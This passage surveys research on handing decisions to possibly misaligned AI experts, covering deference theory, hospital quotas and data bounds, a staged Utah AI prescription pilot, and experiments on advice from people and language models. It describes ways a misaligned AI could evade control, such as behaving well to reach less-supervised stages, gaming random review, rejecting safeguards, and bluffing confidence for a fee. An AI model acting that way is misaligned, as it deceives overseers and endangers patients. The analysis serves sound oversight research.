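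The secured loan helps because it does better than tossing a coin between a full loan and a refusal, whether or not the applicant repays. Lending half the usual sum would not help, because she would earn £3,000 if the applicant repaid and lose £2,000 if not, which is the same on average as the coin toss.

All of these thresholds are based on worst-case assumptions about misaligned AIs. In the version with only two actions, if she knew that misaligned AIs approved or refused at random, she could follow a fully informed AI whenever α was above 0.2 instead of 0.6. Herrmann and colleagues do assign probabilities to how misaligned AIs behave, and they ask the broader question of when she should hand over a whole range of decisions.

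### What it takes to hand over every decision

Suppose first that the expert and the principal share the same values and differ only in their beliefs. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that the principal defers to the expert if, for every decision, she would rather use his opinions than her own. They compare this to giving him power of attorney.

They prove that she defers to him in this sense exactly when she *totally trusts* him. Let X be any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff from a bet, and let E(X) be his estimate of it. Total trust means that for every X and every number t,

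her expectation of X, given that E(X) ≥ t, is at least t.

In other words, if she learns that his estimate is at least 10, hers must become at least 10 too.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the principal thinks two possibilities are equally likely, say that part A failed or that part B failed. If A has failed, the expert is 80% confident that it was A, and if B has failed, he is 90% confident that it was B. If she learns that he is at least 80% confident in A, she can be certain that it was A, so her confidence rises at least as high as his. The condition also holds for every other quantity, so she should let him decide. On an even £1 bet about which part failed, he always picks the right side and wins £1 for her, while she would break even on average if she chose for herself.

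She doesn't need to agree with him exactly. An older principle, *Reflection*, requires her to adopt whatever opinions she learns he has. She violates it in the example, because she becomes certain of A when he is only 80% confident. Dorst and colleagues object that Reflection makes it impossible to defer to a modest expert, one who isn't sure that his opinions are the ones to trust. If she supposes that his opinions are the expert ones, she must be certain that they are. He isn't certain of this, so she can't share all of his opinions.

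The usual repair is for her to adopt the opinions the expert would have if he learned that his were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their counterexample, the expert is 80% confident in whichever of two possibilities is false. The repaired principle lets her defer to him, although he would lose every even bet he made for her. Total trust does not. They also show that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

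An expert who is slightly overconfident may still be an excellent guide to most decisions, but the person he advises can't let him make all of them. Suppose he says he is 99% sure, but statements he makes with that confidence are true only 90% of the time. He would accept a bet on her behalf that wins her £1 if he is right and costs her £20 if he is wrong, and she would lose £1.10 on average.

### Why any disagreement in values is enough to rule it out

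If the expert's values may also differ from hers, the requirement is stricter still. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should be willing to hand over every decision only if, for each combination of beliefs and values she thinks he might have, he would share every preference between options that she would have after learning that the combination was his. If he thinks one event is more likely than another, she mustn't then think the opposite.

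The proof uses any disagreement to construct a decision that the expert would get wrong. Suppose one possible type of expert would choose option b where the person seeking advice would choose a. She can then imagine a choice between a and b that affects the outcome only if her expert is of that type. If she lets him decide, she sometimes loses and never gains.

For example, suppose an AI is aligned with probability 99.9%, and the decision is whether to install a free safeguard that does nothing unless the AI is misaligned. An aligned AI would be indifferent, so its advice would be worth nothing, and a misaligned AI would reject the safeguard. The person it advises should therefore make this decision herself, however small the probability of misalignment. By contrast, the bank manager could let the same AI decide on every loan.

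The theorem assumes that the expert is certain of his own beliefs and values, and that the principal might face a very wide range of choices, including ones that depend on what kind of expert he is. If she can rule out such choices, she can tolerate more disagreement.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a decision-maker and an underconfident weather forecaster who shares her values. She thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster will say either 60% or 40%, and she knows it always rains after he says 60% and never after he says 40%. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She should let the forecaster decide whether to buy it.

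If the price is 50p, he buys the ticket only when it is going to rain, and she gains 25p on average instead of nothing. If the price is below 40p or above 60p, he does what she would have done without him. So he never makes her worse off. But if she heard his forecast, they would disagree about some prices. At 90p, for example, he turns the ticket down even when he forecasts 60%, although she would then know it was a bargain.

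This is consistent with the theorem because the ticket depends only on the rain. Suppose someone offered her a ticket at 90p that would be cancelled without charge unless the forecaster said 60%. She would buy it and he wouldn't, so she would lose by letting him choose.

### A misaligned expert on a limited range of problems

In practice, a principal usually hands over a particular kind of decision. For these decisions, Herrmann and colleagues compare her expected loss from mistakes when she decides herself with her expected loss when the expert decides. A mistake is either accepting a bad option or rejecting a good one, and they weight each mistake by its size.

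Suppose a company director has to accept or reject projects that are equally likely to be worth anything from −£10,000 to £10,000, and she can't tell them apart. Her adviser knows what each is worth, but he earns a commission, so he recommends every profitable project and any that would lose her less than £2,000. If she decides alone, her mistakes cost £2,500 per project on average, whether she accepts everything or nothing. If she follows his advice, that falls to £100, so she gains £2,400 of the £2,500 she could gain from a perfectly aligned adviser.

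The same adviser would be harmful on a narrower range. If every project were worth between −£2,000 and nothing, he would accept them all and lose her an average of £1,000 on each, while she would have rejected them. A principal who doesn't know which range she will face has to weigh the results for the two ranges by how likely each range is.

An expert's values can also differ from those of the person he advises in a less obvious way than through a commission. In a variant of Herrmann and colleagues' example with Alice and Bob, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each with equal probability. Alice would leave it shut, because opening it would lose her $12.50 on average. Bob again knows one value that it doesn't hold, but he weighs each gain or loss by the square root of its size, so a loss of $400 matters only four times as much to him as a gain of $25. He sometimes opens the box when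 Alice, knowing what he knows, would not. She still gains $22.92 on average by letting him decide, compared with $29.17 if he shared her values.

The paper concludes that she should use him even for a fee of $50. That can't be right if she cares only about her average payoff, because the fee is more than twice what he adds to it.

An expert may also have access to better opportunities, which Herrmann and colleagues call his *reach*. In another example, Alice can come across three boxes, and Bob can come across those three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values and follow the same rule for when to open a box. If every box within reach is equally likely to turn up, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.90, so she should be willing to pay him up to 1.23 to act on her behalf. Greater reach can be a disadvantage, since an expert may come across worse problems than Alice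 would or have more harmful options.

These calculations need estimates of the expert's knowledge, values and reach. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that someone making small, repeated decisions could learn by trial whether the expert is worth using. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm that alternated between deciding and delegating tended to settle on the better choice. They acknowledge that this approach is less suitable when the stakes are high. Learning by trial also assumes that the expert behaves the same way throughout, unlike the informant who told the truth about a small shipment so that he could lie about a large one.

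## A hospital that limits what an AI sees and how many it may treat

The bank manager could only decide how closely to follow the AI's verdicts. A hospital that lets an AI choose which patients to treat can also withhold the data a misaligned AI would need to identify patients the treatment would harm.

In the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang study a hospital that limits what data the AI sees and how many patients it may treat. The hospital has sorted its patients into groups, for example by age, and knows what share of each group a treatment helps. It also has data such as scans and genetic markers, but only the AI knows how these predict success. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps him and −1 if it harms him, and leaving him untreated is worth 0. Without the AI, the hospital should therefore treat everyone in a group if more than half would benefit, and no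 one otherwise.

For each group, the hospital sets a *quota*, the share of patients the AI must treat. It also chooses *bounds* on the data. Bounds of 1/3 and 1 mean that, whatever the AI reads in a patient's file, that patient's chance of benefiting is between 1/3 and 1. The AI then decides which patients fill the quota. The hospital may not be able to tell whether the AI chose the right patients, but it can easily count how many it treated. Similarly, fair-lending examiners check each group's approval rate for signs that they should look further.

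An aligned AI chooses patients to maximise the hospital's payoff, and a misaligned one chooses them to minimise it. The hospital scores its limits by Hurwicz's weighted sum of the best-case and worst-case payoffs, with a weight of η on the worst case. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the data are as useful for predicting success as the bounds allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the data are as useful as possible for doing harm.

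### Nine hundred patients

Suppose a treatment helps 4/9 of a group and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. Out of 900 such patients, 400 would benefit. If the hospital treats nobody, it gets 0.

The hospital would do better without the AI than by giving it all the data and having it treat 400 patients. In the best case, the AI treats the 400 who benefit, and the hospital gains 400. In the worst case, it treats 400 of the 500 whom the treatment harms, and the hospital loses 400. The score is therefore 3/8 × 400 − 5/8 × 400 = −100, or −1/9 per patient.

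Now suppose the hospital sets bounds of 1/3 and 1 and a quota of 1/6, or 150 patients. In the best case, the data identify 150 patients who are certain to benefit, and an aligned AI treats them. Of the remaining 750 patients, 250 would benefit, which exactly meets the lower bound of 1/3. A misaligned AI would fill the quota from these 750, helping 50 patients and harming 100. The hospital gains 150 in the best case and loses 50 in the worst, so the score is 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50 = 25, or 1/36 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang prove that no other combination of bounds and quota scores higher.

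| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital doesn't use it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | +400 | −500 | −162.5 |
| Quota of 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Quota of 150 | +150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| Bounds of 1/3 and 1 | +150 | −250 | −100 |
| Bounds of 1/3 and 1, quota of 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

Neither limit is enough by itself. With only the bounds, a misaligned AI could treat all 750 patients who have a one-in-three chance. With only the quota, it could fill all 150 places with patients who are certain to suffer harm.

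### What a quota can't do

When the AI sees all the data, the hospital risks losing as much as it might gain, which is 400 units with a quota of 400 and 150 units with a quota of 150. A smaller quota reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same amount.

The same is true when the treatment helps most patients. Suppose it helps 700 out of 1,000, so the hospital gets 400 by treating everyone. If the hospital gives the AI all the data and a quota of 700, its payoff could rise by 300 to 700 or fall by 300 to 100.

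Fudenberg and Liang plot the best case against the worst case and call the undominated combinations the *risk-reward frontier*. With unrestricted data, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1. It runs from the *distrust point*, where the hospital ignores the AI, to the *reliance point*, where the quota equals the share of patients who would benefit. A hospital should choose the distrust point if its η is above one half and the reliance point if its η is below that. Fudenberg and Liang therefore warn against using limits on treatment rates alone.

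Frankel's school benefited much more from its quota for each grade because its teacher, unlike a misaligned AI, never wanted to reverse the ranking.

Bounds on the data change the ratio of the hospital's possible gain to its possible loss. With a lower bound of 1/3, each patient the AI treats adds 1 in the best case and subtracts only 1/3 in the worst, so the ratio is 3. When η is 5/8, the hospital needs a ratio of at least 5/3.

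### Why the bounds are one-sided

Under the best bounds in the example, the AI can be certain from the data that a patient will benefit from treatment, but never that it would harm him. The hospital treats nobody in this group by default, so it needs the AI only to find the patients who should be treated. An aligned AI that can fill its quota with patients who are certain to benefit doesn't need to know for certain that others would be harmed, but a misaligned AI would use that knowledge to choose whom to treat.

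Limiting good news too would make both cases worse. Suppose the data could never raise a patient's chance of benefiting above 7/9. With a quota of 225, an aligned AI would help 175 patients and harm 50, for a gain of 125. A misaligned one would help 75 and harm 150, for a loss of 75. The score would be zero, and no other quota would score higher. If the hospital limited only good news, with bounds of 0 and 2/3, its best quota would be 600. It would then risk losing 200 to gain 200, the same ratio as with no bounds.

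To see how high the lower bound should be, let p be the share of patients who benefit and t the lower bound, and leave the upper bound at 1. The data can then single out at most a share (p − t)/(1 − t) of the group as certain to benefit, and this is the best quota. Each patient treated adds 1 in the best case and costs 1 − 2t in the worst. The score per patient in the group is therefore

S(t) = (p − t)/(1 − t) × [(1 − η) − η(1 − 2t)] = (p − t)/(1 − t) − 2η(p − t).

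Raising t makes each treatment safer but leaves fewer patients who are certain to benefit. The derivative is zero at

t = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

which is 1/3 when p is 4/9 and η is 5/8. If the formula gives a negative number, the hospital should set no lower bound, and if it gives p or more, the hospital should not use the AI.

| Weight on the worst case | Lower bound | Patients treated out of 900 | Best case | Worst case |
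|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 400 | +400 | −400 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 229 | +229 | −112 |
| 0.625 | 33% | 150 | +150 | −50 |
| 0.80 | 41% | 51 | +51 | −9 |
| 0.90 or more | 44% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hospital with a weight below about 0.28 should let the AI see everything. With a weight of 0.80, the hospital should still use the AI, but only for about one patient in 18.

In a group where the treatment helps most patients, the limits are reversed. The hospital treats nearly everyone and uses the AI to find the few to leave out. The data can prove that the treatment would harm a patient, but they must not make any patient look too likely to benefit, because a misaligned AI would use that information to leave out the patients who need the treatment most. If the treatment helps 700 patients in 1,000 and η is again 5/8, the upper bound on a patient's chance of benefiting is 75% and the AI leaves out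 65 patients. In the best case, the treatment would have harmed all 65, so the hospital gains 65 compared with treating everyone. In the worst case, it would have helped three quarters of them, and the hospital loses 32.

### Which patients to hand over first

A hospital may have several such groups and want the AI's help with only some of them. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups.

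| Age | Share who benefit | Distance from one half | What the hospital does without the AI | Most it can gain per unit of risk | Weight at which it drops the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.06 | Treats nobody | 9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.20 | Treats everyone | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.40 | Treats nobody | 1.25 | 0.56 |

As the hospital becomes more cautious, it withdraws the AI first from the over-75s, then from the middle group, and last from the youngest, whose success rate is closest to one half. It withdraws the AI in this order because the bounds protect patients least in the groups with the clearest outcomes. The lower bound can't exceed the group's average success rate. For the over-75s it can be at most 10%, so if a misaligned AI treats ten of them, it may harm nine and help only one. In the youngest group the lower bound can be nearly 4/9, and a misaligned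 AI would then harm only slightly more patients than it helped.

The last two columns are related because the hospital should use the AI in a group only if it can gain more than η/(1 − η) per unit of risk. At a weight of η = 0.90, the threshold is 9, which is the most the hospital can gain per unit of risk in the youngest group.

A hospital that keeps its bounds fixed moves along a chain of straight segments on the graph of best and worst cases, with one segment for each group in which the bounds make the AI worth using. It starts at full distrust and hands over one group at a time, beginning with the group that offers the most best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss. At each kink, it has finished handing over one group and has not started on the next. A hospital that can also adjust its bounds loosens them in the groups it has already handed over as it becomes less cautious.

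The threshold is 50% only because helping a patient and harming one count equally. If harm counted one and a half times as much, treatment would be worthwhile only above a 60% chance of success. The hospital would then keep the AI longest for patients aged 40–75, whose 70% chance of success is closer to the new threshold.

The ordering doesn't depend on how serious the treatment is. If every gain and loss in a group were ten times as large, the best and worst cases would both grow tenfold, and the hospital would hand the group over at the same weight. Many hospitals would want to be more careful with heart surgery than with skin cream, but they would have to choose a higher weight for surgery to do so.

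### The earlier version

In the Fudenberg and Liang paper of September 2025, the hospital chose which attributes to show the AI and asked it to report how those attributes predicted success. The report had to agree with what the hospital already knew, such as the average success rate. Instead of setting a quota, the hospital then treated every patient whose reported chance of success was at least one half.

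The AI can lie a great deal and still pass that check. Suppose a treatment helps 40 patients in 100, and an attribute divides the 100 into subgroups of 40 and 60. In the worst case, the patients who benefit are exactly the smaller subgroup, but the AI reports a success rate of zero there and two thirds in the larger one. The reported average is still 40%, so the hospital doesn't detect the lie. It treats the larger subgroup, and none of those 60 patients benefit.

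The 2025 paper's answer was to let the AI see attributes that pick out small groups of patients. If the treatment helps 25% of patients and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the rest, the AI can cause the hospital to mistreat at most 1%. It can't get the larger group treated, because a reported success rate of one half in that group would contradict the known average. This protection is weaker when about half of all patients benefit, since the AI can then get either group treated. The frontier for such a population has two segments, which meet at what the paper calls a "hedge point".

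In the 2026 version, the quota directly limits how many patients the AI can affect. Fudenberg and Liang prove that a hospital that already sets quotas and bounds gains nothing by also choosing how common each attribute is. They also show that the hospital can do at least as well with a quota as by asking for a report, because under a quota a misaligned AI can influence only which patients the hospital treats, not how many. The earlier version already included the one-sided bounds, but only for populations in which at most a third of patients need treatment.

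### Whether a hospital could set these limits

The bounds are the hardest part to put into practice. The hospital must know that nothing in a file can lower a patient's chance of benefiting below 1/3, without knowing how the files predict success. If the AI finds a pattern in scans that no doctor has noticed, a patient's chance could fall outside a bound the hospital thought was safe. Even then, the quota would limit the loss in the example to 150. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital can find or construct data with any bounds it likes, and leave deriving the possible bounds from the data themselves to future work.

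The paper mentions banning some inputs, making variables coarser and using transformations designed to protect privacy. By adding noise, a hospital could guarantee a minimum chance that each patient the AI picks will benefit from treatment, even if the hospital doesn't understand its data. Suppose it replaces three files in four with the file of a random patient from the same group, and the AI can't tell which ones. If 4/9 of the group would benefit, then however bad a file looks, the patient's chance of benefiting is at least 3/4 × 4/9, or 1/3.

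But the noise also weakens good news. A file that would otherwise prove that the treatment works raises the patient's chance only to 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/9, or 58%. Each treatment then adds at most 1/6 and can subtract as much as 1/3, which is a worse ratio of gain to loss than the hospital would get with the original files. To get a one-sided bound, the hospital needs data that are informative in one direction only, such as a genetic marker that occurs only in patients who respond to a drug but that many responders lack. It would have to establish this through ordinary medical research before using the marker as a safeguard.

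The exact quota would also require an aligned AI to treat 150 patients even if the data turned out to be useless. The AI would in effect choose them at random, and the hospital would lose about 17. With a maximum of 150 instead, the AI could treat nobody. The two rules have the same best and worst cases, and therefore the same Hurwicz score, but the maximum is clearly better.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

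A pilot in Utah uses some similar limits. In October 2026 the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial acne prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system is for adults whose acne is not severe, and it offers only topical treatments. It has to select from preapproved options, using facial images and structured clinical data.

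Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's rules. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third.

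The short list of treatments is a permitted set like the one the town treasurer gave her engineer. It limits the harm from any single prescription, whatever the reason for a bad choice. Such a set needs commitment, and the state has committed to this one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla Health allows the company to provide only the services in its approved proposal, and requires all parties to sign any change to it.

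The limit on inputs is less like Fudenberg and Liang's. A facial image may show that a treatment suits a patient or that it doesn't, and restricting the AI to images and structured data doesn't specifically limit either kind of evidence. The limits of 100 and 500 also differ from treatment quotas, because they cap the number of patients in a stage rather than the share who get a prescription. Like a quota with unrestricted data, they reduce both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

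Nolla Health says it started with acne because the condition is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence." Fudenberg and Liang's hospital would start with the patients whose outcomes were least certain, without favoring low-stakes cases. But their hospital decides only once. In a pilot meant to help the state learn, low stakes are a sensible choice because mistakes made along the way do less harm. Fudenberg and Liang list learning about the AI over time as an open question.

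The stages are closer to the models of repeated advice. They are a reasonable test of competence, which is probably the main worry with an acne app. They would reveal much less about an AI that behaved well in order to reach the later stages, like the informant who told the truth about the small shipment. In the first stage such an AI would have nothing to gain from a bad prescription, because the physicians would stop it. The random sample in the third stage is harder to game if the AI can't tell which prescriptions a physician will review. If it wrote ten bad prescriptions that caused no noticeable side effects, the sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one.

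Rare harms could also go undetected. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious adverse event, the hospital would have a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

In May 2026, before the acne pilot began, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected to this kind of loosening in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, writing that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Occasional review can still deter a company that would lose its authorisation if a physician found bad prescriptions, but it does little for a patient whose prescription nobody checks, unless he notices a side effect.

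The agreement bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. This gives the company a reason to prevent bad prescriptions even when no physician is reviewing them. Liability would affect a misaligned AI only through what the company did to control it. The models in the earlier sections mostly leave out this kind of safeguard, and the engineer and the stock analyst faced no direct penalty for misleading advice.

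Utah is now considering general rules that depend on when a clinician reviews the AI's work. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, posted on 24 November, that defines three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews its action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Under these definitions, the acne system would start as assistive and probably become directive in its second stage. In the third stage, when physicians no longer look at most of its prescriptions, it would be close to autonomous.

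## How people and language models give and use doubtful advice

A physician who reviews an AI's acne prescriptions can approve a bad one or reject a good one. Models of advice mostly ignore such mistakes. They assume that a misaligned expert takes every chance to mislead and that the principal draws exactly the right conclusion from the advice. In experiments, people and language models often pass up chances to mislead when they give advice, and often draw the wrong conclusion when they receive it.

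### People reveal too much and believe too much

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; published in 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the expert. He sent a message about it to the principal, who chose a whole number from 1 to 9. If she missed the true number by x, she earned 110 − 10x^1.4 points. He earned points by the same formula, but his target was the true number plus a gap, d, which both knew. The three main sessions had 28 to 32 students each, and no two students played together more than once.

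The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means two numbers always move together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Gap d | What the expert can convey in theory | Message and true number: predicted, actual | Choice and true number: predicted, actual | Principal's points: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110, 102 |
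| 1.2 | Whether it is above 3 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95, 94 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87, 84 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.21 | 72, 66 |

As the theory predicts, the experts' messages conveyed less information as the gap grew. But in every row except the first, they revealed more than the best equilibrium allows. Principals also relied on the messages more than they should have. With a gap of 4, principals earned 66 points, but they would have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5.

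The principals could have gained from listening if they had discounted the messages correctly. When an expert with a gap of 4 said "5", the true number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases. A principal who chose 3 in response would have earned about 80 points, compared with 70 for choosing 5.

Cai and Wang explain the results by sorting the students into types, and they could classify about three quarters of them this way. Some experts told the truth, and others named the number they wanted the principal to choose. Some principals believed what they heard, and others subtracted the gap. Both kinds of principal make mistakes when paired with the wrong kind of expert. With a gap of 4, a principal who subtracts 4 from an honest "7" misses by 4, and so does one who believes an expert who says "7" when the true number is 3. The students showed no clear sign of learning, even over 31 rounds.

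In theory, an expert's bias doesn't shift the principal's choices on average. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* checks this prediction against Cai and Wang's data and finds that principals' average choices were biased in every version of the experiment. When the expert's and principal's preferred choices were 4 apart, the experts earned 37 points instead of the predicted 29.

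Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested whether people reveal so much only because they have to name a number in the laboratory. The study had 74 participants, about half of them in sessions where experts could write whatever they liked. The true number lay between −100 and 100, and the expert wanted the principal to choose a number 40 or 80 above it.

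| Gap | Principal's average miss in the best equilibrium | With numbers | With free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| 80 | 50 | 50 | 47 |

Free text made the advice more informative. These principals also did at least about as well as the theory predicts, while Cai and Wang's did worse, so trusting advice too much does not always hurt the principal. The experts gained more from free text than the principals did, mainly when the gap was 80.

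In both experiments, the principal knew the expert's bias. An earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016) was closer to the investor's problem with her stock analyst, because each of two competing experts had private information about his own preferences. The experts again revealed more than the theory predicts, but they exaggerated increasingly over the rounds, and communication broke down. The extra honesty people show in the laboratory may therefore not last when the principal can't tell what an expert wants, although competition between the experts may also have contributed to the breakdown.

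### Language models add their bias to the truth

The expert in *Truthful AI Advisors* is a language model. The researchers gave it a number between 0 and 1, its own bias, and both sides' payoffs, and asked for a single message. They collected 39,569 messages from eight models, with biases from 0 to 0.12.

The models reported the true number plus their bias, instead of sorting numbers into intervals as Crawford and Sobel's experts do. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. An engineer who did this with a bias of £50,000 would say a £400,000 bridge needs £450,000, and a treasurer who knew the bias could subtract it to get the exact need. The models didn't exaggerate further to offset such a correction.

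At the largest bias, the models averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), while the best equilibrium would score 0.18. This average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which gave answers in the wrong format too often. The results were almost the same whether the researchers told a model to maximise its own payoff or to be honest.

This kind of exaggeration does limited harm even to a principal who doesn't know about the bias. If she took every report at face value, she would lose at most b², or 0.0144 at the largest bias. In the best equilibrium, where she knows the bias and allows for it, she would lose 0.0352.

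Some of the models could have been vaguer. When the researchers told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. When the researchers instead gave a false hint, with two more intervals than any equilibrium can have, Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. This suggests that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes worked out the answer itself.

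The first version of the analysis missed this ability because the program that read the messages treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. As a result, the analysis showed GPT-5.5 using only two intervals, although the model had correctly stated a seven-interval partition in 80% of the affected messages. The researchers found the error by checking the wording of the messages.

However, the experiment gave the models no reason to be vague. The principal was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the truth, so it could undo any regular exaggeration. Against this program, a model with a bias of 0.04 loses 0.0016 if it reveals everything and 0.0148 if it uses the equilibrium intervals. According to the paper, the results don't show what the models would do if being vague helped them. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, where a bluff could earn the AI a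 fee, a language model reported high confidence on more than half of the tasks it was likely to fail. The difference may come from the incentives, though the models and the tasks also differed.

### An algorithm that learns what to say

Language models learn habits of honesty in training. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study an expert without such habits, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It keeps an estimate of how well each message has worked in each state, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. Their example is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. In their model, the principal knows how the algorithm currently uses messages and responds as well as she can.

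If the two sides have the same goal, the algorithm learns to send informative messages even when its first messages are random. In each of 1,000 simulations with 21 possible states, it achieved at least 98%, but not all, of the possible gain from communication.

The algorithm is biased if its reward is greatest for a higher action than the one that is best for the principal. Calvano and colleagues prove that once this bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is a stable outcome. In the simulations, the biased algorithm learned to use one message for all the highest states and nearly one message per lower state, but it never settled on which message meant what.

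Exaggeration causes the cycle. In a low state, the algorithm learns that sending the message for the state above gets it a higher action. As it does this in one state after another, it stops sending the lowest message except in occasional trials. The principal then has little reason to connect that message with any particular state, so she responds with an average action. This makes the message worth sending in the middle states, so the algorithm starts using it there and the cycle continues.

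Both sides did better in these simulations than in the best equilibrium. The principal benefits because she always keeps up with the changing language, which a person probably could not do as well. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a principal who adapts more slowly than the algorithm would get less information, and perhaps none. They did not test the algorithm on people.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

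A separate problem is how well people use advice from someone who isn't trying to mislead them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest x-rays from 324 real patients. For each patient, the radiologist saw the x-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists assessed the same patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget their earlier answers. The researchers judged every assessment against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

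The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident and hurt when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident.

The radiologists didn't ignore the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined the two with the formula

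final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)ʷ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵛ.

For a radiologist who follows Bayes' rule, both powers are 1, and the likelihood ratio covers only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The estimates showed that the radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment (w was smaller than v), which the paper calls *automation neglect*. The estimates also showed that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same x-ray.

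Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her 75% sure of a disease, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow and, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. She should stay at 75%, because the prediction adds no new information. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure. If she also underweights the AI, with w at one half, she ends up 84% sure, so in this case one mistake partly corrects the other.

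Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI assistance can be harmful when people double count evidence, but not when they only underweight the AI's advice. A doctor who has looked at the same x-ray as the AI might therefore clip its report correctly and still become too confident, by counting the x-ray's evidence twice.

Given these mistakes, the best system sends most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own assessments, the best system would send many more cases to a radiologist who can see those predictions. Better training might therefore help, although the participants had already seen the AI's output for fifty sample patients before they started.

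Radiologists may also accept more of an AI's findings as they gain experience with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%. Some still rejected half of its findings, while others accepted almost all of them.

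This could mean that the radiologists learned how good the AI was, or that they stopped checking it so carefully. Some evidence suggests they had reason to trust it. When they diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologists and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. But treatment may have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime. Whatever the reason, an AI that behaved well for a year in order to do harm later would meet less resistance in the second year.

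### Showing people less of what the AI knows

If people misuse exact predictions, the designer of an AI system can show them something simpler. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan specialists decide whether to approve simplified versions of real applications, and paid them a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's score as an exact percentage. Three more saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

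The group with the 50% threshold did best. Its decisions were correct 4 percentage points more often than the exact-score group's and 6 points more often than the group's with no AI. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the exact-score group and someone who used the information perfectly. Decisions also took about 7% less time than with exact scores.

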